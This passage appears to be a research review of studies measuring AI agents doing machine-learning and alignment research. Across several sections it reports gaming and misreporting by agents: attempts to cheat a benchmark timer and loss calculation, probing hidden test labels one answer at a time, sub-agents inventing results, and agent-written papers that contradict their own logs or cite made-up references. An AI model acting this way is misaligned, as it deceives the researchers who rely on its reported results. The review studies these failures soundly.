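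The agent may have remembered later records, so even a gain this small might come from copying. METR saw this problem when it started agents from record 12, which dates from November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and began with one from record 14. GPT-5.5 mentioned no later records, but several of its changes closely resembled changes in them. METR therefore did not use these runs as evidence. It is unclear how much of the 9.3% depended on memory.

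Copying clearly mattered in an experiment that allowed it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on another track of the speedrun. Contestants on this track may change only the optimizer and related settings, and they try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. After about 10,000 training runs, Opus 4.7 reached it in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. But both agents could read other people's pull requests, which supplied the main parts of the winning optimizer. People also intervened about 100 times. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

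In August 2026, Prime Intellect repeated the experiment without internet access, using 18 models and 153 runs. The agents started from an optimizer that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim, still awaiting acceptance, was 2,600. To count as an improvement, a version had to reach the target on average over eight fixed seeds, with a margin that luck alone would meet about once in a thousand tries. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, so it closed

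(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 81.7%

of the gap. Opus 5 closed 53.6%, Opus 4.8 39.4% and GPT-5.5 only 8.1%.

The agents could not have downloaded these gains, so copying from other contestants is a much weaker explanation here. The winning methods still resembled published ones, and Prime Intellect found nothing fundamentally new in them. The scores also somewhat overstate the models' typical performance, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs for each model and continued only the most promising one. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, or 8% of the gap.

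Most of the models found similar ideas, but the best ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models abandoned a whole family of ideas after one unlucky seed or treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Stronger models reran experiments with borderline results and retried old ideas once the rest of the optimizer had changed.

### The expenditure horizon

Recovering 9.3% of human progress sounds poor, but the humans had five months and the agent had less than three days. In July 2026, METR proposed a fairer comparison, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress. Let A(x) be the percentage improvement that an agent achieves after spending x dollars, and let c be what people have to spend for each 1%. The horizon is the value of x for which

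A(x) = x / c

The horizon is the budget below which the agent achieves more than human experts for the same money and above which it achieves less. If the agent does better at every budget, there is no horizon.

To estimate c for the speedrun, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These records took 142 hours in total and improved the training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the work behind every pull request. This gave about 10 hours for each 1%, but the model's estimates were too low for the six records from the interviews. METR therefore multiplied by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

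Uncertainty in the correction alone puts the cost anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. METR thinks its estimate is probably too low because it leaves out some of the human work. One contributor had spent roughly 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas in general, while METR's total for everyone's work on all the records is only 1,650 hours. The estimate also leaves out people who tried but never set a record. It excludes GPU costs too, but these were small, at $3,000 to $4,000 for each of the two contributors across all their records.

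Comparing by cost makes the NanoGPT-Bench result look better. METR estimates that people did about $200,000 worth of work on the speedrun between January 2025 and April 2026. If Intology's five months were typical of that period, 9.3% of the progress in those months would be worth about $6,000. Eight GPUs for 2.7 days cost about $1,300 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, plus an unknown amount for tokens. The agent may therefore have been good value, if its gains were real and did not come from memory.

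### What the agents achieved for $10,000

METR started six models from record 78, which takes about 86 seconds, so a 1% improvement saves less than a second. Each agent had 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and computing over five days. METR kept the timer and the loss calculation in files that the agents couldn't edit, because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the test. Afterwards, METR took each version of the code that an agent had claimed as progress and reran it at least 40 times.

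The progress that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 reported was due to luck and disappeared on re-validation, so their horizons are $0. The other four models made real gains, with horizons from $600 to $3,300.

Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon. At $3,300, a person would be expected to achieve

3,300 / 2,500 = 1.32%

and the agent had achieved the same. For the full $10,000, a person would be expected to achieve 4%, but Opus 4.8 ended at only about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and ended at about 1%. These gains are equivalent to one or two typical human contributions, and METR concludes that agents working alone had made little difference to the speedrun.

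The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If experts are cheap to hire, they overtake the agent before it has found much, but if they are expensive, even the agent's small gain is worth a lot. METR spent less than $14,400 on every run, so that figure rests on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more with further spending. The order of the two models is also uncertain because METR ran each only once.

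METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes were good enough to merge. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, which produced roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The best idea was a faster way to load training data, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring where the program spent its time. One rejected change froze part of the model when the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which helped reach the target in this contest but would be too fragile elsewhere. If only mergeable changes count, Opus 4.8's gain falls to about 0.9%, and its horizon is at most 0.9 × $2,500 = $2,250.

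METR compares the pattern to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the fruit within its reach, and after that, spending more money gains very little. Running the agent twice can't double the gain either, because the second run would mostly find the same improvements. For the same reason, an agent should do worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on. Record 78 includes Station's changes, so METR's agents may have had fewer easy improvements left to find.

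It makes sense to stop using an agent well before its horizon. Suppose an agent achieves 1.2% with its first $1,000 and nothing more after that. Its horizon is $3,000, because a person needs that much to achieve 1.2%. Spending another $2,000 on the agent would be a waste, so it is better to switch to a person after the first $1,000. The agent has then saved $2,000 compared with paying a person for the same result. METR calls this amount the cost saving and considers it a slightly better measure of an agent's economic value than the horizon, but harder to estimate.

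METR's method works only for problems with a clear score and fairly steady progress, and it covers only agents working alone. The speedrun is a single problem, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they train their models on it. METR also thinks its harness wasted money, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

### TasteVal

An agent's result on the speedrun depends on its programming as well as its choice of experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) try to measure only the choice of experiments. Their benchmark has eight new machine-learning problems, and the model under test may not write or run any experimental code. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, carries it out and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next. It has 40 GPU-hours on one H100 and at most 120 hours of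 elapsed time.

The tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they did not use. It starts with about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The model must choose 500 million of them, and the coding agent trains a small language model on the selection. The score is the average loss over the nine languages, weighted equally even though the pool has over a billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The first experiment in the sample exchange is a baseline for judging cleverer selections. It gives every language an equal share and repeats the Zulu text to fill its share.

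The coding agent is instructed to send back any description that leaves out an important detail, so that it doesn't contribute its own ideas. It may not suggest further experiments or explain the results. Two language-model monitors check the messages in both directions. The model under test sees validation scores, but its final result comes from test data it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts used the same coding agent with the same limits, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The comparison favours the experts, because the baseline for each task is the best expert attempt, whereas each model's result is an average over six runs per task.

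### Working out a compute multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needs to reach it

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after using all 40 GPU-hours, and the model passes 1.0 after 20 hours. The multiplier is the expert's hours divided by the model's, or 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes its 40 hours with 0.6, and the expert had passed 0.6 after 8 hours, the multiplier is 8/40 = 0.2. They combine the multipliers from different tasks with a geometric mean, so a model with multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another gets 1 overall.

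Direct comparison with the experts works badly for models that are much better or worse than them. For example, if a model passes the expert's final score, the comparison measures only how soon it did so, not how much it improves afterwards. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4, and convert the results into multiples of the expert baseline.

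The table shows some of the 20 models in the main comparison. The final score is rescaled so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
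| Best human expert | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.24 to 1.11 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model here whose whole interval lies above the expert baseline. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies greatly between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one task, but comparing every model on the other seven barely changes their results.

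Agents and experts given equal computing still differ greatly in cost. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including the coding agent and the GPU, while an average expert run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. One expert attempt therefore costs as much as about 32 attempts by Opus 5.5. More reasoning also improves a model's results. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest.

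### Two rates of progress

The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that. The final score doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. At its rate since December, the compute multiplier would grow 16-fold in a year, while the final score would less than double.

Both trends come from the same runs. Late in a run, extra computing usually improves the score only slowly, so a slightly better score can represent a large saving in GPU-hours. For example, Opus 5.5's compute multiplier is 2.30, but its final score is only 14% above the expert's. The 3-month figure is relevant to someone who wants the same result with less computing, while someone who wants the best possible result from 40 GPU-hours should expect much slower progress.

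Jaffe and Sherburn give a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the faster doubling time, or roughly a 130-fold to a 5-fold increase in a year. The evidence for a break in December also depends somewhat on the two newest models. When they left those out, the break remained significant in 82% of the random resamples, compared with at least 91% in their other checks.

They also tested whether separating the two roles had put models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.8 got a multiplier of 0.80 when it wrote all its own code and 0.84 when it only gave instructions, so the separation made no measurable difference.

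### Withholding the scorer

Researchers often have to decide for themselves how to measure progress. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the validation data, the scores and the scoring rule from four tasks. They told the models only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier on these tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

About half of the models' advantage therefore seems to depend on having a reliable score to follow, though with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the scores while working and might also have done worse without them, so 0.54 is probably too low for a comparison under the same conditions.

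Both models responded by making their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its prediction of the hidden test's contents. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly.

### No invented methods

Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe, a "composed" one combines known parts in a new way, and a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one part. None of the submissions counted as "invented", which required at least one part that doesn't exist in the literature. A search of about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the best runs found no inventions either.

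The experts didn't invent anything by this standard. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The result therefore can't show that people are more inventive than models, and it may mean that combining known methods is the best use of 40 GPU-hours on a new problem. The models relied less on tuning as they improved. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, while most from runs above 0.5 were composed.

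Experts were still better at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

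METR found that agents fall behind people after a few thousand dollars, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best model outperforms experts at a thirtieth of the cost. Much of the difference is due to the models. METR's two best were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which also have multipliers below 1 on TasteVal. GPT-5 gained nothing on the speedrun and needed about eight times as much computing as the experts on TasteVal. The two studies rank these three models in the same order. In Prime Intellect's August runs, Fable 5 closed ten times as much of the gap as GPT-5.5, which suggests that newer models would do much better on the speedrun, although those runs used a different track.

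The difference in problems probably matters too. METR's agents had to improve code that people had been refining for almost two years, while TasteVal's tasks start from a deliberately weak solution. Competently combining known methods can produce a large gain on a new problem, and the models mostly did this. Early in the speedrun, each 1% improvement similarly cost only about $200 in human work, because contributors could import techniques that others had already developed.

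People can also make the easy gains on a fresh task. In METR's apple-picking model, earlier human work makes further progress harder for both agents and people without changing how they compare, and only earlier work by agents puts an agent at a disadvantage. If that is right, the freshness of TasteVal's tasks explains less of the difference than it seems to. Nobody has tested this by comparing the same agents with people on old and new versions of one problem.

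The budgets also differ. With 32 GPUs, METR's agents could use 40 GPU-hours in an hour and a quarter. Agents have usually done best on small budgets, as they did on RE-Bench, so a larger TasteVal budget might favour the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear sign of this. On four tasks, they also compared scores by total spending, and Opus 5.5 consistently scored higher than the experts for less money. Its expenditure horizon on those tasks is therefore undefined, at least within the budgets they observed.

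The comparisons also involved different kinds of human experts. The speedrun's contributors include people who worked on the same code for months, and METR's estimate covers only those who eventually set a record. TasteVal's experts knew the research area but were new to the task. They also had to use an unfamiliar system, which rejected more than five of their experiments per run, usually because the experts had left out details. These rejections didn't use any of their GPU time, but they did take effort to deal with.

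Jaffe and Sherburn list several reasons why TasteVal may overstate what models can do in real research. Its tasks fit on one GPU, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. The model never has to choose which problem to work on. On the other hand, they made little effort to find the best prompts and harness, and they spent far less on the models than on the experts.

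## Whether results carry over to larger models and open-ended questions

TasteVal's designers chose its problems, which all fit on one GPU. Developers want methods that also work on far larger models and on other data, and researchers often start from a question that has no scorer. Success on a small, scored task is good evidence about these cases only if somebody has tested each step in between.

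### From small models to large ones

Most training experiments use small models because large ones cost too much to train repeatedly. Sometimes the results carry over. For example, the changes that Karpathy's agent found on a 12-layer model also sped up a 24-layer one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested more systematically how past improvements in training depend on the amount of computing.

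They describe an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, f. If the old method needs an amount of computing C to reach a certain loss, the new method needs only C/f. To see how f can change, suppose that the loss follows a power law, as it roughly does for language models:

L = E + a × C^(−α)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and α determines how quickly the rest falls. If the new method has the same E but its own constants, a′ and α′, setting the two losses equal gives

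f = (a / a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

When both methods have the same exponent, C cancels out, so the gain is the same at every size. When α′ is larger, the gain grows with the amount of computing. With α = 0.07 and α′ = 0.10, for example, a thousand times as much computing makes the gain eight times as large. When α′ is smaller, the gain shrinks, and above some amount of computing the new method is worse. A test on one small model gives a single value of f, which is compatible with all three cases.

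Gundlach and colleagues trained models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The biggest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If that trend continued up to the computing budgets of 2023, the LSTM would have needed about 350 times as much.

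They then undid four later refinements of the transformer, such as newer ways of encoding word order. This made training less efficient by roughly the same factor at every size. Most of the individual refinements they tested cut the required computing by less than half. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement over the LSTM at small scale, compared with the 21.7-fold improvement predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

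Agents in loops like autoresearch mostly find modest changes of this kind. If these changes behave like the refinements, they should still help on a larger model, but multiplying the gains in the agent's log will overestimate their combined effect.

Small experiments can mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues worked out how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text, and their influential recommendation used comparatively little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in the earlier experiments. The two rules are about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan's group tested, but their efficiency differs beyond it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the newer rule cut the computing needed by a factor of 3.7.

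None of the improvements the researchers measured vanished at larger scale, although the formula allows it. They warn instead about methods that make small models worse but large ones better. An agent that keeps or reverts each change after a five-minute run would discard such a method.

The figures for 2023 are extrapolations from small models. The transformer and the newer scaling rule account for 88% of the estimated progress on a logarithmic scale, and would still account for most of it if the gap between the exponents were 25% larger or smaller than measured. But researchers have spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

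*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason why so much progress favoured large models. Developers were increasing their computing budgets throughout this period, so they may have concentrated on methods that suit large models. The record would then be a poor guide to what agents could find if they looked for improvements to small ones. The paper also describes an extreme case in which capability equals

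min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the computing used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms achieve nothing until T grows. In such a world, agents could discover excellent methods and have to wait for larger computers to benefit from them.

### Taking a method to other data

Agents may also find methods that work only on the data they were using. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on a problem from alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. The problem is that people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. To simulate this, a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, and the agents must find a way to train the strong model well despite the weak model's mistakes.

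The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (result − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.75.

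Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 each started with a different broad research direction and shared their findings and code. After five days and a combined 800 hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

The comparison favored the agents, because they could invent methods and had the researchers' code to start from. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, a shorter account of the experiment, calls the agents' time "five further days". The costs were probably similar, though. The agents cost about $18,000, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour.

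The 0.97 is probably too high because the agents could submit predictions for the test data without limit. Some tried many seeds and used the model that happened to score highest to train the next one. Agents also changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct labels from the resulting scores.

Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the methods also worked for judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They allowed themselves to adjust only the settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate there.

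Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates how likely each of the weak model's labels is to be wrong, partly by comparing it with the strong model's prediction. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too slight to correct many labels. They suspect that they failed to elicit those preferences, since they had only asked the model to answer A or B. Both failures seem to have happened because the method depended on something the strong model could do in one setting but not in the other.

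Even a test on unfamiliar data can miss this kind of dependence. On the mathematics problems, the agents found that the most common answer was often the correct one. Shortcuts like this also worked on a test set from different competitions, so the methods appeared to generalise without solving the intended problem. Wen and colleagues recommend developing methods on several datasets and testing them on entirely new ones.

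### Experts' ideas against the agents' best

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) followed much of this advice in August. Its agents tried to train small models to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour: sycophancy, obeying jailbreaks, following instructions hidden in data, seeking power, deception, hallucination, social bias, violating privacy, reward hacking, and concealing uncertainty. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

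The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the evaluators calculated what fraction of the gap a method had closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, its ordinary mean is 33% but its geometric mean is zero. The evaluators also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

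For every behaviour, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. When agents worked with only one benchmark, the result did not generalise, so using several benchmarks seems to have mattered. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the difference in size between the original models and a leading commercial model is much greater than that.

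Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested over 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score in an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is more encouraging than the failed transfer to Sonnet 4, but Wen and colleagues moved a finished method to a new model, while this agent searched for a method on the model itself. The agent was also optimising the audit score, which covered only the ten behaviours.

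To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the evaluators then used it to train models with three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after 6.4 hours on average.

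Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers could not see a result and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck has probably inflated it. The results on the unseen benchmarks confirm that the agents' improvements are real, but the size of their lead over the experts is much less certain. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

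Thirty runs that started from an expert's idea did about as well as thirty that didn't. In the April study, broad and varied directions had improved results, while specific ideas written in advance had made them worse. Agents may therefore benefit from being directed to a neglected area but not from a detailed proposal, although the two studies also used different models and problems.

In both studies, the researchers could check the agents' claims with a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers alignment research that is much harder to check. It mainly warns that agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly believing that the problem is solved. Adding more agents or computing power would not remove this danger if all the agents missed the same errors.

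### Giving agents an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues developed the shadow evaluation to test agents on research that has no scorer. They give an agent the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent can't have seen the answer, and the graders have usually spent months on the same question.

The agent's questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and were worded without hints at a solution. The first was whether changes to a language model's weights could control its personality traits separately and in combination. The second concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data without retraining for each new table. The agent had to design an alarm that detects when the model's accuracy drops on new data, without access to the correct answers.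 The alarm also had to use some property particular to this kind of model.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness, with web access, GPU credits and $3,000 to spend on the model. It could send drafts to a sub-agent acting as a reviewer and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The agents originally had five days, but both submitted papers that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject", so the evaluators gave them a sixth. The evaluators also fixed a fault in the harness and asked for a more readable rewrite.

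The original authors rejected both papers. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1, the lowest score.

In the personality project, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. Africa pointed out that this could make the agent's control over the trait look stronger than it was. The agent had also chosen the traits by hand. A comparison with a rival method on the same training budget then overturned the paper's main claim.

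In the TabPFN project, the agent tried six approaches in the first 14 hours. All six failed, and the agent wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offer no advantage. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts can't show that no method would work. It recommended a simpler alarm instead, which Nguyen considered a copy of earlier work. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on naturally changed data.

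The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both graders said the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own. Africa was also interested in the finding that a model could adopt the style of a misaligned model without giving misaligned answers. The main agents caught five cases in which sub-agents had invented or misrepresented results, and none of these reached the final papers.

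From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires. They drew broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.
- They did not respond creatively to criticism. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.
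- They did not return to the beginning when an approach failed. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never started again, although they could have given a new sub-agent a clean start.
- They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model budget, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection by its reviewer.
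- They drifted away from their instructions. The agent on the personality project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them at NeurIPS.

To see whether these failures were specific to Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, under the same time and budget limits. This agent found a dataset that had changed naturally, a clear improvement, but its experiments were still too small and it produced no new method. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving only a few hundred dollars of it for writing the paper.

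### How much two rejections prove

Two failures in two attempts rule out only success rates above about 78%, by the same calculation used for personal reports. Kirgis and colleagues accept that their sample is small and call the evidence early, but they say similar failures appeared in all five runs, including two pilots and the Codex check. This makes the failures less likely to be accidents, but every run used one of the same two questions, so agents might do much better on others.

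The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and both are co-authors of the evaluation. They may have preferred their own solutions. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a comment he would have left out of a real review. Kirgis and colleagues respond that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they published the reviews so that others can judge the criticisms. This answers the concern well for faults that any expert can check, such as a circular measurement or a general claim based on six failed attempts, but less well for the scores on originality and significance.

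A better harness might have helped. The fault in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost part of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the two runs failed in similar ways despite the different number of restarts, and that Codex does not have this fault. However, they spent less time preparing the Codex harness and used it on only one paper. They had also asked Claude Fable 5, after the pilots, to improve the OpenClaw set-up, with little success.

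Some of the team's leading members are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely soon. They acknowledge that this could have affected their choice of questions and their reading of the logs. To limit the effect, they included collaborators who disagree with them and recorded predictions before the experiments. The median predicted chance that the agents would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%. The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents failed because they lacked creativity or because they became locked into an early belief.

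The instructions may also have contributed, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed. This could have encouraged the TabPFN agent to present its failure as a general result. Kirgis and colleagues think a human researcher would have changed direction earlier, while there was still enough time and money to try something else.

They plan to repeat the method on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Newer models choose experiments much better than Opus 4.8 on TasteVal, but much of that advantage seems to depend on having a score to follow. In November, METR found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, which suggests that models still have a weakness in judgment.

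### A hundred and seventeen papers

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers many more papers in much less depth. Three agents each produced three papers on each of 13 computer science topics. They chose the questions, ran the experiments and wrote the papers with only brief guidelines. The 117 papers cost about $1,000 in total.

An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code an average of 5.45 out of 10. It gave 5.42 to a typical human submission to ICLR 2025, another leading conference. Three other AI reviewers then read each paper along with its code and logs, and two of the study's authors inspected everything. This produced a very different picture:

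| | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Kimi Code, K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, paper only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that don't match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Codex reported its work most accurately but often avoided addressing weak evidence by calling its paper a pilot study. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but followed its plans least closely. Running Codex on eight faster GPUs instead of one did not raise its scores, so its main weakness was probably experiment design.

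Zhang and colleagues conclude from AI reviews and their own inspection that none of the 117 papers meets the standard of a top conference. No conference reviewed the papers. The mismatches between papers and results are the strongest evidence because anyone can check them. The AI reviewers' scores are less reliable. On 200 human-written papers, the paper-only AI reviewer's average scores for accepted and rejected papers differed by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers.

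This also limits what we can learn from the AI reviews in the shadow evaluations. The reviewers correctly rejected two bad papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would do the same. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) has a similar problem. Its agent chose its own questions and produced five papers, which AI reviewers considered good enough or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of the main conference. Nobody had calibrated these judgments against human decisions. The reviewers also rated the papers' novelty low. Changing one or two sentences in the instructions changed the kind of research the agent did.

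### What peer review can measure

Human reviewers accepted an AI-written paper before any of these studies. Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Its developers submitted three papers from the second version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, where reviewers did not know who wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues report that one scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers then withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Workshops usually accept less developed work than the main conference. Later that year, Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference, though people helped prepare it and respond to the reviewers.

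Blind review removes one of the main weaknesses of shadow evaluations, since reviewers can't mark a paper down for being written by an AI. It also holds the paper to the same standard as human researchers' work. An acceptance shows that a paper persuaded a few reviewers, but it also depends heavily on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

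Luck matters even more when papers are cheap to produce. At the cost per paper in Zhang and colleagues' study, an agent could write 100 papers for about $900. If each had a 3% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 95% of the time. Readers therefore need to know how many papers the developers submitted and how many they discarded beforehand.

Reviewers also have only a few hours for each paper, and NeurIPS does not expect them to verify every line. They can notice a weak argument or a missing comparison from the text alone. But they would need the agent's files, and time to read them, to discover, as Zhang and colleagues did, that a reported number differs from the one in the log.

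## Measuring people who work with agents

The agents in those studies worked largely alone, but most programmers and researchers use agents as tools. The useful measure for them is uplift, the change in speed or output that AI tools cause. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI.

### A trial decided by coin flips

If a developer uses AI for small fixes and writes difficult features by hand, the tasks done with AI will take less time on average even if AI saves no time. A randomized trial avoids this bias by randomly assigning which tasks the developer may use AI for. Over many tasks, the two groups should be about equally difficult, so AI is the most likely explanation for a large difference in time.

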